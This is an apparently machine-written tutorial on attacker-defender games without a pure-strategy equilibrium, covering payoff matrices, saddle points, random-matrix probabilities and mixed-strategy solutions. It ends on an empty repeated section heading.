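# Attacker-defender games without a pure-strategy equilibrium

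## Attackers, defenders and the payoff matrix

Attacker-defender games are among the simplest models in game theory. The attacker picks a target or a method, and the defender picks something to protect. The defender wants the two choices to match, and the attacker wants them to differ.

The pattern also occurs well outside warfare. *Bilateral Conflict* (Holt and Palfrey, 2022), a laboratory study of such games, starts with invasions and terrorist attacks on airports or pipelines, but it also includes a centrist politician who must choose a policy position to fend off a challenger from the left or the right. A goalkeeper facing a penalty has much the same problem. In many of these contests, whatever definite choices the two sides make, one of them will wish it had chosen differently.

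### Choosing without seeing

In the basic model the two sides choose simultaneously, meaning that neither knows the other's choice when making its own. The choices need not happen at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two competing firms planning marketing campaigns. One may commit months before the other, but they still move simultaneously as long as neither learns the other's decision before making its own. Ordinary chess is a sequential game, because each player sees the last move before replying.

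A guard roster that a security chief draws up on Monday and a break-in on Friday can be simultaneous moves. If the burglar sees the roster, or watches the building long enough to work it out, the moves are no longer simultaneous, and the result is a different game that needs a different analysis.

When neither side can see the other's choice, each has to reason about what the other expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, rocks sometimes fall on another, and cobras live on the last. With nobody in pursuit, the fugitive simply takes the safe bridge. If a hunter with a gun is on the far bank, and can catch the fugitive only by waiting at the right bridge, the choice is harder. The hunter will expect the fugitive to take the safe bridge, so the one with falling rocks may be better. But the hunter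 can follow that argument too, and wait there instead. The hunter can work out any reason the fugitive finds for preferring a particular bridge, and the fugitive can do the same with the hunter's reasons.

Real conflicts can have this structure. Holt and Palfrey discuss work by Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Michael Gibilisco on rebel attacks on oil infrastructure in African countries. In their model, the rebels choose a location to attack, either a critical facility such as a refinery or some point along the pipelines, and the government chooses a location to defend. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

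### The two-site example

Suppose there are two sites. The defender can guard only one and the attacker can attack only one. The table gives the attacker's gain for each combination.

| | Attack site 1 | Attack site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard site 1** | 2 | 7 |
| **Guard site 2** | 8 | 4 |

The numbers come from one of the games that Holt and Palfrey had students play. They point out that the attacker's payoff can be read as the probability that the attack succeeds. With payoffs in tenths, an attack on site 1 succeeds two times in ten if the guard is there and eight times in ten if the guard is at site 2. An attack on site 2 succeeds four times in ten if the guard is there and seven times in ten if not. The guard therefore lowers the attacker's payoff by 6 at site 1 and by 3 at site 2.

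A *pure strategy* is one definite choice, such as "guard site 1", and each side here has two. In games with several moves, a strategy must specify what to do in every situation that might arise, but here each side moves only once. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined a finite game by a finite list of pure strategies for each player and a payoff to each player for every combination of those strategies. A *payoff matrix* is a table of this information.

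Each cell of the matrix above needs only one number because the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Where the table shows 7, the attacker's payoff is 7 and the defender's is −7. The attacker wants the number to be large, and the defender wants it to be small.

The two players' payoffs need not sum to zero. Holt and Palfrey paid their students ten cents per unit and added $1.20 to every defender payoff so that nobody would lose money. A defender who guarded site 1 against an attack on site 1 earned $1.00 while the attacker earned $0.20, and the two amounts also added up to $1.20 in every other cell. Adding the same amount to all of one player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which of that player's options is better, so the game is strategically the same. Conversely, if every change in the players' strategies,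 including mixed strategies, that helps one side hurts the other, then the game is a zero-sum game with one side's payoffs rescaled and shifted. This theorem of Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou appears in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022).

The oil model is such a game. The government's loss from a successful attack differs from the rebels' gain because the government also pays for repairs, which don't benefit the rebels. But the loss is the same multiple of the gain at every location, so rescaling one side's payoffs makes the game zero-sum. Other conflicts fail the condition. Holt and Palfrey mention that a safe escape route would change only the attacker's payoffs. If just one target had such a route, attacking there would be worth more to the rebels without increasing the government's loss.

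### Best responses

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the opponent. The attacker's best response to a row is the column with the largest number in that row. The defender's best response to a column is the row with the smallest number in that column, because the defender loses the amount shown in the cell.

If the defender guards site 1, the attacker gains 2 by attacking site 1 and 7 by attacking site 2, so it attacks site 2. If the defender guards site 2, the attacker gains 8 by attacking site 1 and 4 by attacking site 2, so it attacks site 1. The defender does best to guard whichever site is attacked, losing 2 instead of 8 at site 1 and 4 instead of 7 at site 2.

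Neither side has a choice that is best whatever the other does. Holt and Palfrey designed the game this way to exclude *dominated* strategies, which pay less than some alternative against everything the opponent might do. If the 8 were changed to a 3, site 1 would be hardly worth attacking even when unguarded, and attacking it would become a dominated strategy. Attacking site 2 would pay more in both rows (7 against 2, and 4 against 3), so the attacker would always choose site 2, and the defender, anticipating this, would guard it.

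### Equilibrium, and what it does not mean

In that altered game, "guard site 2, attack site 2" is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The attacker gets 4 and would get 3 by switching alone, while the defender loses 4 and would lose 7 by switching alone. This is a *pure equilibrium* because both strategies are pure.

In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own choice while the other side's choice stays the same. It need not be a compromise or an outcome that both sides are content with, as people often assume. In the altered game, the attacker would rather hit an unguarded site 2 and gain 7, while the defender would rather see the attacker waste effort on a guarded site 1 and lose only 2. Neither can bring about its preferred outcome alone, so both stay where they are.

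The prisoner's dilemma is the standard demonstration that an equilibrium can even be an outcome both sides dislike. In the version that Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use, the police hold two suspects in a robbery and can prove only a lesser crime. If both keep quiet, each gets one year in jail. If both confess, each gets six. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets seven years. Counting payoffs as years of freedom out of the next seven, with the first suspect's payoff first, the matrix is:

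| | Keep quiet | Confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep quiet** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **Confess** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each suspect gets more by confessing, whatever the other does (7 instead of 6 if the other keeps quiet, and 1 instead of 0 if the other confesses). The only equilibrium is therefore for both to confess. Both would prefer the outcome where they both keep quiet, but then either could get 7 by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that letting the suspects talk beforehand doesn't help, because nothing enforces a promise to keep quiet and each has a reason to break it.

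In a zero-sum game, the attacker and defender never agree that one cell is better than another, because moving between cells either leaves both payoffs unchanged or raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. They therefore have nothing to bargain over. This is true of every zero-sum game, including those with a pure equilibrium, such as the two-site game with the 3 in it. The disagreement therefore cannot explain why some zero-sum games have no pure equilibrium.

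An equilibrium is also not necessarily a forecast of how people will play. Osborne and Rubinstein stress that the concept identifies stable outcomes without explaining how players would reach them, and they give an example in which most players don't. In the traveler's dilemma, two people each name a number of dollars from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and then whoever named the higher number gives $5 to whoever named the lower. Unless both say 180, at least one of them could gain by undercutting or matching the other, so that is the only equilibrium. Of some 21,000 game theory students around the world who answered the question, 22% said 180 and 43% said 300. One explanation Osborne and Rubinstein offer is that the students cared about more than the money. They may, for instance, have disliked taking a few dollars from someone who wasn't trying to outsmart them. If so, the students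 may have been playing well in a game with different payoffs.

### What the numbers stand for

That explanation depends on what a payoff is. Payoffs are *utilities*, numbers that represent how a player ranks the outcomes, given everything the player cares about. Money is one of those things, and in laboratory experiments it is often a reasonable substitute for utility. If a suspect would feel guilty about betraying a silent partner, the 7 in the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong number for that suspect, and if both suspects would feel guilty enough, keeping quiet becomes an equilibrium. A terrorist group's payoff might depend on publicity, and a government's on the number of lives saved.

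When a player knows what the other will do, the best response depends only on the order of the player's payoffs. Changing the 8 in the two-site matrix to 80, for example, would not change the attacker's best responses. When a player is uncertain, the sizes of the payoffs matter too. Suppose the attacker thinks the guard is equally likely to be at either site. Attacking site 1 gives the attacker 2 or 8, an average of 5, while attacking site 2 gives 7 or 4, an average of 5.5, so site 2 is the better choice. If the 8 were an 80, site 1 would average 41 and be the better choice. Game theorists call this average, weighted by the probabilities, the *expected payoff*, and they normally assume that players choose whatever makes it largest. This assumption becomes important when players use *mixed strategies*, which means they deliberately choose at random.

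Attacker-defender games also assume that both sides know the matrix. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* states that each player knows the other's payoffs as well as their own. In Nash's formulation, the players act independently, without communicating or planning together. None of this requires the players to think deeply. Many theorists apply the same mathematics to firms, countries or bees, provided that they behave as if they were maximising something.

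The assumption that both players know the payoff matrix is probably the least realistic one for real conflicts. Holt and Palfrey could satisfy it by showing both players' earnings in every cell of an on-screen table. A government defending pipelines has to guess what each target is worth to the rebels, and the rebels have to guess what it is worth to the government. Outside researchers know even less about these values, which is a large part of why Holt and Palfrey ran an experiment.

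### No cell to rest in

We now return to the original matrix, with the 8 restored, and assume both sides know it fully. Any pure equilibrium must be one of its four cells. Nash (1950) stated the test conveniently in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. One set of strategies *counters* another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that counters itself.

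| Pair of choices | Attacker's gain | Who would switch | Pair that counters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1, attack 1 | 2 | Attacker, to gain 7 | Guard 1, attack 2 |
| Guard 1, attack 2 | 7 | Defender, to lose only 4 | Guard 2, attack 2 |
| Guard 2, attack 2 | 4 | Attacker, to gain 8 | Guard 2, attack 1 |
| Guard 2, attack 1 | 8 | Defender, to lose only 2 | Guard 1, attack 1 |

The game has no pure-strategy equilibrium because in each of its four cells exactly one player would gain by switching strategies. Following these switches leads through all four cells and back to the start. The fugitive and the hunter went around the same kind of circle, but here we can check that it never ends.

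The circle comes from the four payoffs, and changing the 8 to a 3 was enough to break it. It doesn't depend on either side being careless, and better intelligence about the payoffs would not help because both sides already know them exactly.

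## Why some payoff matrices have no stable pair, and how to find out

The two-site game loops because the defender wants the two choices to match and the attacker wants them to differ. No cell is stable, because the attacker gains by switching sites when the choices match, and the defender gains by switching when they differ.

A loop occurs only if the attacker would rather switch targets than face the guard, whichever site is guarded. Opposed aims alone are not enough. With a 3 in place of the 8, the aims are still opposed, but the attacker stays at site 2 even when the defender guards it.

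### Marking the best responses

One test works for every finite matrix. Go through the rows and mark the attacker's best response in each one (A), then go through the columns and mark the defender's best response in each one (D). If there is a tie, mark all the tied cells. A cell with both marks is a pure equilibrium, because each choice in it is a best response to the other. The original matrix looks like this:

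| | Attack site 1 | Attack site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard site 1** | 2 (D) | 7 (A) |
| **Guard site 2** | 8 (A) | 4 (D) |

No cell has both marks. With the 8 changed to a 3, the attacker's mark in the lower row moves one cell to the right:

| | Attack site 1 | Attack site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard site 1** | 2 (D) | 7 (A) |
| **Guard site 2** | 3 | 4 (A, D) |

The cell with the 4 is now a pure equilibrium, usually called a *saddle point* in a zero-sum matrix. In this layout, its number is the largest in its row and the smallest in its column.

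Another procedure follows the switches from some starting cell, without marking the matrix first, until they stop or repeat. Players take turns switching to their best response to the other's current choice. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini analyse this procedure, called *best-response dynamics*, in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (2022). If neither player's payoffs tie, the process either stops at a pure equilibrium or cycles forever through a fixed set of cells, called a *trap*. A trap always has an even number of cells, at least four. A matrix without a pure equilibrium must therefore contain a trap, and the one in the two-site game has four cells.

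The reverse does not always hold. Suppose the defender can also patrol between the two sites and the attacker can also split its force and hit both.

| | Attack site 1 | Attack site 2 | Split the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard site 1** | 2 (D) | 7 (A) | 6 |
| **Guard site 2** | 8 (A) | 4 (D) | 6 |
| **Patrol between** | 3 | 4.5 | 5 (A, D) |

The old loop is still there, so players who start in any of the four original cells will go round it forever and never reach the stable pair, "patrol between, split the attack". In a matrix without ties, a loop rules out a pure equilibrium only if one side has just two choices. The loop then passes through both choices and the other side's best response to each. Any stable cell would have to be one of these, and none of them is stable. When both sides have three or more choices, every cell needs checking.

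The process can cycle only when the players' interests conflict. If both players had identical payoffs, every switch would raise their shared payoff, so the process could never return to a cell it had left. In a zero-sum game, each switch helps the player who makes it and hurts the other, so each player's payoff can rise and fall indefinitely.

### Comparing guarantees

Zero-sum matrices allow a different test, based on the result each side can guarantee. A cautious attacker compares the worst outcome of each choice. Attacking site 1 could bring as little as 2 and attacking site 2 as little as 4, so attacking site 2 guarantees at least 4. The defender could lose as much as 7 by guarding site 1 and as much as 8 by guarding site 2, so guarding site 1 limits the loss to 7.

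*Zero-sum games and saddle point equilibriums*, a set of lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses the words "floor" and "ceiling" for these two guarantees. The floor can never be above the ceiling, because if both sides make their cautious choices, the payoff is at least the floor and at most the ceiling.

With pure strategies, a saddle point exists exactly when the most the attacker can guarantee (the floor) equals the lowest cap the defender can put on its loss (the ceiling). Suppose both equal v. The row that caps the defender's loss at v and the column that guarantees the attacker v meet in a cell that contains v. No other cell in that row is larger and no other cell in that column is smaller, so neither side gains by switching. Conversely, if there is a saddle point, its row caps the defender's loss at the number in the cell and its column guarantees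 the attacker the same number, so the floor and ceiling must be equal.

In the two-site game the floor is 4 and the ceiling is 7, so there is no saddle point. The cautious choices, "guard site 1, attack site 2", give the attacker 7, and the defender would then wish it had guarded site 2. Changing the 8 to a 3 leaves the floor at 4 but lowers the ceiling, because guarding site 2 can now cost at most 4. The saddle point is worth 4 to the attacker. Any number up to 4 in place of the 8 would do the same, and any number above 4 restores the loop. (Where a gap remains, randomising lets each side guarantee itself something better than it can with a pure strategy.)

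This test fails outside zero-sum games because it assumes the opponent's only aim is to lower the player's payoff. Suppose two friends want to meet, at the station or at the café, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Neither can guarantee more than 0 by choosing one place, but an opponent who chose one place could not hold a friend below 1, because the friend could go there too. Despite this gap between 0 and 1, meeting at the station and meeting at the café are both pure equilibria.

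### Two shortcuts

Deleting dominated choices makes a matrix smaller without changing its equilibria, because a dominated choice can't be part of any equilibrium. Each deletion may also make other choices dominated. Suppose the two-site game has a third site, a remote shed with little in it. A guard sent there is so far away that attacks on the other sites have slightly higher payoffs than usual.

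| | Attack site 1 | Attack site 2 | Attack shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard site 1** | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| **Guard site 2** | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| **Guard shed** | 9 | 8 | 0 |

At first no defence is dominated, because guarding the shed is the best reply to an attack on it. But attacking the shed gives the attacker less than attacking site 2 in every row, so that column can be deleted. Guarding the shed then loses more than guarding site 1 against either remaining attack, so that row can be deleted too. This leaves the original 2×2 matrix, where no row or column is dominated. In the version with the 3, deletion would continue until only the saddle point remained.

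Deleting dominated options seldom reduces a large game to a single cell. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, calculated how often it does so when the players' rankings of their options are random and independent. The chance is 3/4 in a 2×2 game and about 0.35 in a 2×10 game, and it falls towards zero as options are added. Deletion can still be useful when one side has far fewer options than the other. Against an opponent with two options, a player with a hundred has on average about five that no other option dominates. When both sides have many options, almost all of them survive.

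A 2×2 zero-sum matrix with no ties has no saddle point exactly when both numbers on one diagonal are larger than both numbers on the other. In the two-site game, 8 and 7 are both larger than 2 and 4, so there is no saddle point. With 3 in place of the 8, there is a saddle point, because 3 is larger than 2 but smaller than 4.

The shortcut works because any two numbers on different diagonals share a row or a column. Comparing the diagonals therefore involves the same four comparisons that determine who switches in each cell. When both numbers on one diagonal are larger than both on the other, the switches form a loop. The conditions that Holt and Palfrey imposed on their laboratory games to rule out dominated choices amount to this diagonal test, with the attacker's payoff higher for both mismatches than for both matches.

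### One sensor, two routes

When the payoffs don't sum to zero, the guarantee test and the diagonal test no longer apply, but marking best responses still works. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, which studies where to put sensors in a network that intruders may cross. To show that a pure equilibrium need not exist, they use two separate routes to two different targets and a defender with a single sensor that never misses.

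The defender can leave the sensor unused or put it on either route. The attacker can stay away, take one route, or use both at once. For each route used, an undetected intrusion gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, and a detected one gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. The table lists the defender's payoff first, with each side's best responses in bold.

| | Stay away | Route 1 | Route 2 | Both routes |
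|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sensor** | **0**, 0 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | −2, **6** |
| **Sensor on route 1** | **0**, 0 | **1**, −1 | −1, **3** | **0**, 2 |
| **Sensor on route 2** | **0**, 0 | −1, **3** | **1**, −1 | **0**, 2 |

None of the twelve cells has two bold numbers. If there is no sensor, the attacker uses both routes, and the defender would then rather have a sensor on either one. If the sensor is on route 1, the attacker does best to use only route 2, since adding route 1 would cost it 1. The defender would then rather have the sensor on route 2, which sends the attacker back to route 1. As Lin and colleagues point out, imperfect sensing can't be to blame, because the sensor is perfect. The trouble is that the attacker's best route changes with the sensor's position. (They also analyse what happens when the attacker can observe the defence.)

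A second perfect sensor would create a pure equilibrium. With both routes covered, the attacker would do best to stay away, and the defender would then get 0 whatever it did. This equilibrium is fragile, because the defender would switch the sensors off if they cost anything to run.

### When defence costs money

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game with no stable pair. The attacker can corrupt the data from which a group of vehicles jointly learns to recognise false safety messages. The attacker decides whether to attack and the defender decides whether to switch on a defence, and both actions have a cost. The defence makes an attack less successful but does not stop it altogether.

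Suppose that when an attack on an undefended target succeeds, the attacker gains 10 and the defender loses 10, and that both figures fall to 2 when the target is defended. Defending therefore reduces the defender's loss from an attack by 8, but costs the defender 3. Attacking costs the attacker 5. The defender's payoff again comes first.

| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend** | **−5**, −3 | −3, **0** |
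| **Don't defend** | −10, **5** | **0**, 0 |

Each cell has exactly one bold number, so there is no pure equilibrium. An undefended target attracts an attack, which makes the defence worth paying for. The defence then makes the attack unprofitable, and without an attack the defence is a waste of money.

Two conditions produce this loop. The cost of attacking must lie between what the attacker gains from a defended target and what it gains from an undefended one (here 5 lies between 2 and 10). And the defence must cost less than it saves (3 against 8). When either condition clearly fails, a pure equilibrium appears:

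| Change | Pure equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack costs 1 instead of 5 | Defend, attack | Attacking pays even against the defence |
| Defence costs 9 instead of 3 | Don't defend, attack | The defence costs more than it saves |
| Attack costs 11 instead of 5 | Don't defend, stay away | Attacking never pays |

"Defend, stay away" can't be in the list, because if the defence costs anything and no attack is coming, the defender does better without it. So in this model, a defence that deters attacks, as many people would hope, can never be part of a pure equilibrium.

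A more effective defence also makes the loop more common, because the saving determines how wide the range is for each cost. With a saving of 8, the loop occurs for any attack cost between 2 and 10 and any defence cost between 0 and 8. If the defence were perfect, so that the attacker gained nothing from a defended target, both ranges would run from 0 to 10.

### No equilibrium, or more than one

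Some games are hard to play because they have several pure equilibria. In a game of chicken, for example, two neighbouring states in a border dispute can each escalate or back off. If both back off, each gets 3. If only one escalates, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both escalate, each gets 0.

| | Back off | Escalate |
|---|---|---|
| **Back off** | 3, 3 | **1**, **5** |
| **Escalate** | **5**, **1** | 0, 0 |

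Two cells have both numbers in bold. In each, one state escalates and the other backs off, and each state prefers the equilibrium in which it escalates. Both cells are stable once reached, but the matrix does not determine which one the states will reach. If each state pursues its preferred equilibrium, both escalate and get 0.

A player in the escalation game can gain by announcing a choice and sticking to it, whereas a defender with a single guard in the two-site game has to be hard to predict. A state that has visibly committed to escalating gets 5, because the other state's best response is to back off. A defender who announces "guard site 1" loses 7, and one who announces "guard site 2" loses 8.

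Zero-sum games never have chicken's problem. They can have several saddle points, but all of them have the same payoff and are *interchangeable*, meaning that if each player picks their part of any saddle point, the two choices together form a saddle point. The proof in the HKUST notes compares four cells. Suppose one saddle point is in row 1, column 1 and another is in row 2, column 2. The first is the largest number in its row, so it is at least as large as the number in row 1, column 2. That number is at least as large as the second saddle point, which is the smallest in its column. The same argument using row 2, column 1 shows that the second saddle point is at least as large as the first. All four numbers are therefore equal, and the other two cells are also saddle points.

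The notes illustrate this with a small version of Nim, in which players take coins from piles and whoever takes the last coin loses. With two piles of two coins, the second player has a strategy that wins whatever the first player does, so every entry in that strategy's column of the matrix is a saddle point.

Many security problems have interchangeable equilibria even though their payoffs don't sum to zero. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) proved this for all equilibria, including mixed ones, of games in which a defender assigns guards to targets and extra protection for a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. A defender who has computed one equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't need to worry that the attacker is playing a strategy from a different equilibrium.

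### How often a random matrix has one

In 1957, A. J. Goldman worked out the probability that a random zero-sum payoff matrix has a pure equilibrium (saddle point). As *The Probability That a Random Game Is Unfair* (Cover, 1966) states, an m×n matrix whose entries are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution has a saddle point with probability m!n!/(m+n−1)!.

Ties have probability zero, so the matrix has at most one saddle point, and the probability that it has one is the sum of the probabilities for its mn cells. A cell is a saddle point if it is larger than the n−1 other cells in its row and smaller than the m−1 other cells in its column. Together with the cell itself, these make m+n−1 numbers, which can be ranked in (m+n−1)! equally likely orders. In (m−1)!(n−1)! of these orders, the others in the row all come below the cell and the others in the column all come above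 it. The cell is therefore a saddle point with probability (m−1)!(n−1)!/(m+n−1)!, and multiplying by mn gives Goldman's formula.

The probability of a saddle point is 2/3 for a 2×2 matrix, 0.3 for a 3×3 matrix and about 0.0001 for a 10×10 matrix. The 2×2 figure agrees with the diagonal test, since the two largest of four random numbers fall on the same diagonal one time in three, leaving no saddle point. Cook, in *Large matrices rarely have saddlepoints*, checked the formula by generating 10,000 random 4×3 matrices. The formula gives a probability of 0.2, and the share with a saddle point was 0.1997.

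The results are very different when the two players' payoffs are independent of each other. Mixed strategies are hard to compute, and decision-makers dislike them because they mean "leaving the decision to chance", so Dresher (1968), in the RAND Corporation memorandum *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, hoped that most games could do without them. He knew this was false for large zero-sum games, but proved that for random games with independent payoffs, the probability of a pure equilibrium approaches 1−1/e, or about 0.632, as the players' options increase. The limit is the same for any number of players, two or more.

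For two players there is also an exact formula, which Dresher credits to Goldberg, Goldman and Newman. The independent-payoff column below comes from it.

| Size of matrix | Zero-sum | Independent payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.667 | 0.875 |
| 3×3 | 0.300 | 0.786 |
| 10×10 | 0.0001 | 0.672 |
| Limit for large matrices | 0 | 0.632 |

Counting confirms the 0.875. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, uses a classification of 2×2 games into 144 types, according to how each player ranks the four outcomes. Eighteen types, or one in eight, have no pure equilibrium. Another 18 have two and 108 have exactly one, so 126 of the 144 types have at least one.

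The two columns differ because a cell must be a best response for both players to be an equilibrium, and in a zero-sum matrix these two requirements conflict. With independent payoffs, a cell is the row player's best response with probability 1/m and the column player's with probability 1/n. The matrix has mn cells, so it has one pure equilibrium on average, whatever its size. In large matrices the number of equilibria follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the probability of having none is 1/e. In a zero-sum matrix, a number large enough to be the highest in its row is unlikely to be the lowest in its column, and this becomes less likely as rows and columns are added.

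### Why real matrices are not random

A reader of Cook's page objected that the numbers in real matrices are surely not random. This objection is important for attacker-defender games.

The players' payoffs are related, since what helps the attacker usually hurts the defender, even if the amounts differ. Rinott and Scarsini's *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games* allows the two payoffs in a cell to depend on each other. According to Mimun and colleagues' summary of the results, the number of pure equilibria in large games goes to zero if the payoffs are negatively related and grows without limit if they are positively related. Dresher's 0.632 holds only at the boundary between the two. Mimun and colleagues studied positively related payoffs in a model where the second player's payoff in each cell equals the first player's with some fixed probability and is otherwise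 independent. If that probability is one half, a 10×10 game has about 3.1 pure equilibria on average, compared with 1 for independent payoffs.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching, doesn't necessarily help. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) proves that random zero-sum games with many players and enough options almost always lack even an approximate equilibrium if the permitted gain is small enough. That result concerns a growing number of players, so it does not directly describe a contest between one attacker and one defender.

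The other reason is that real matrices have a pattern. Consider a defender with one guard and any number of sites, where the payoff from attacking an unguarded site is the same wherever the guard is. A pair is never stable when the guard and the attack are at different sites, because the defender would move the guard to the attacked site. When they are at the same site, the pair is stable only if the attacker could not get a higher payoff at another site. A pure equilibrium therefore exists only if some site's payoff to the attacker when guarded is at least as high as every other site's payoff when unguarded. In the two-site game neither site qualifies, since 2 is less than 7 and 4 is less than 8. With the 3 in place, site 2 qualifies, because 4 is more than 3.

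Goldman's 0.0001 assumes random payoffs, so it isn't useful for this kind of game with ten sites. If the sites are a refinery and nine bus shelters, the refinery is probably worth attacking even when guarded, in which case there is a pure equilibrium. If they are ten similar airport terminals and a guard makes a real difference, there is none. Whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on how unequal the targets are and how much protection a guard gives, and an analyst can estimate both.

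### Searching a large matrix

Marking every best response in an n×n matrix means reading all n² entries, or a trillion when n is a million. Computer scientists have found a much faster way to find a *strict* saddle point, an entry larger than all others in its row and smaller than all others in its column.

Dallant, Haagensen and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Randomized Algorithm for Finding the Saddlepoint*, used random sampling to reduce the time to a multiple of n. They left open whether a method without randomness could be as fast, and Dallant (2026), in *An optimal deterministic algorithm for finding a strict saddlepoint*, showed that one can. No method can be faster by more than a constant factor, because confirming that an entry is a strict saddle point requires comparing it with the 2n−2 other entries in its row and column.

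The method relies on a quick test of whether a saddle point, if there is one, is above a given threshold. The test walks through the matrix from the top left, moving down if the entry is above the threshold and right otherwise. If the walk leaves through the bottom, every row contains a number above the threshold. A saddle point is the largest number in its row, so it must be above the threshold too. If the walk leaves through the right-hand side, every column contains a number at or below the threshold. A saddle point is the smallest number in its column, so it must also be at or below the threshold. In the two-site matrix with a threshold of 5, the walk goes from 2 right to 7, down to 4 and out on the right, so a saddle point could not be worth more than 5.

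The algorithm picks one entry from each row, spreading its picks over the columns, and uses their median as the threshold. If any saddle point must be above the threshold, the algorithm can remove every column with a pick at or below the threshold, because a saddle point is the smallest number in its column. If any saddle point must be at or below the threshold, it can remove every row with a pick above the threshold. Each round removes at least about a quarter of the rows or of the columns.

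The cuts might all fall on the rows or all on the columns, leaving a matrix much longer on one side than the other. Dallant's new step then removes a fixed share of the longer side in a single pass, so the matrix shrinks by a constant factor each time and the total work stays proportional to n. Deleting rows and columns can create a false saddle point, so the algorithm finishes by checking its candidate against the original matrix.

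Ties make the fast method impossible. Suppose each entry is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the defender wants to know whether some defence stops every attack. Such a defence is a row of zeros, and each zero in it is a saddle point. To rule one out, the defender has to find a 1 in every row, and in each row the 1 may be the last entry checked. Dallant and colleagues proved that random sampling doesn't avoid this problem, so the search still takes time proportional to n² in the worst case.

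## Mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

In a game without a saddle point, any fixed choice is bad if the opponent can guess it. Each side can do better by choosing at random with the right probabilities. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of a player's pure strategies, and the player draws the actual choice according to those probabilities. For example, the defender could guard site 1 with probability 1/2 and site 2 with probability 1/2, though these are not quite the best probabilities for the two-site game.

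### Solving the two-site game

Let d be the probability that the defender guards site 2, so the guard is at site 1 with probability 1−d. The attacker's expected payoff from each attack is:

- site 1: 2(1−d) + 8d = 2 + 6d
- site 2: 7(1−d) + 4d = 7 − 3d

The defender has to assume that the attacker may pick whichever attack yields more, so it wants to minimize the larger of these two numbers. As d rises, the first number goes up and the second comes down, so the larger is smallest where they are equal. Setting 2 + 6d = 7 − 3d gives d = 5/9, and both attacks then yield 16/3, or about 5.33.

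| Chance that site 2 has the guard | Attack site 1 pays | Attack site 2 pays | Most the defender can lose on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 5/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Let a be the probability that the attacker attacks site 1. The defender's expected loss is 2a + 7(1−a) = 7 − 5a if it guards site 1, and 8a + 4(1−a) = 4 + 4a if it guards site 2. The attacker chooses a to maximize the smaller of these, which again happens where they are equal. This gives a = 1/3 and an expected loss of 16/3, the same as before.

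These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. Given the defender's mixture, both attacks have an expected payoff of 16/3, so the attacker cannot gain by switching. Given the attacker's mixture, both defences have an expected loss of 16/3, so the defender cannot gain by switching either. There is no other equilibrium. If the defender guarded site 2 more than 5/9 of the time, the attacker would always attack site 1, and the defender would then always guard site 1, contradicting the assumption. The other possible departures lead to similar contradictions.

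The attacker goes to site 2 two times out of three, even though the guard is there more than half the time. The guard lowers the attacker's payoff by 6 at site 1 but only by 3 at site 2, so attacking site 2 twice as often means that the guard prevents an average loss of 2 at either site (1/3 × 6 or 2/3 × 3). The defender therefore has no reason to prefer one site to the other.

### What mixing buys

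With pure strategies, the attacker can guarantee itself no more than 4, and the defender can't guarantee a loss below 7. With mixed strategies, the attacker can guarantee an average of 16/3, and the defender can keep the average from exceeding that number. If the payoffs are success probabilities in tenths, mixing lets the defender cut the highest chance of a successful attack from 70% to about 53%.

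Game theorists call 16/3 the *value of the game*. The defender's 5/9 is its *minimax strategy*, because it makes the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. In a zero-sum game this is also the defender's *maximin strategy*, which makes the defender's worst-case payoff as high as possible.

The method for finding the odds uses the *indifference condition*. In Nash's version, a set of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy that a player uses gives that player the highest expected payoff available against the others' strategies. All the pure strategies in a player's mixture must therefore have the same expected payoff, and those left out must not have a higher one.

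A game from an exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), *Lecture 14*, shows why it matters which choices an equilibrium leaves out. One army has a single plane and three possible targets. The other has one anti-aircraft gun, which saves whichever target it protects. Suppose the targets are worth 6, 3 and 1. If the gun protects the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, an attack on either does an average of 2 in damage. An attack on the third does only 1, so the plane never attacks it and the gun doesn't need to protect it. Solving for equal average damage at all three targets would give the wrong answer, because one gun cannot reduce the average to 1 at both of the first two. A third target worth more than 2 would need some protection.

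### When defence costs money

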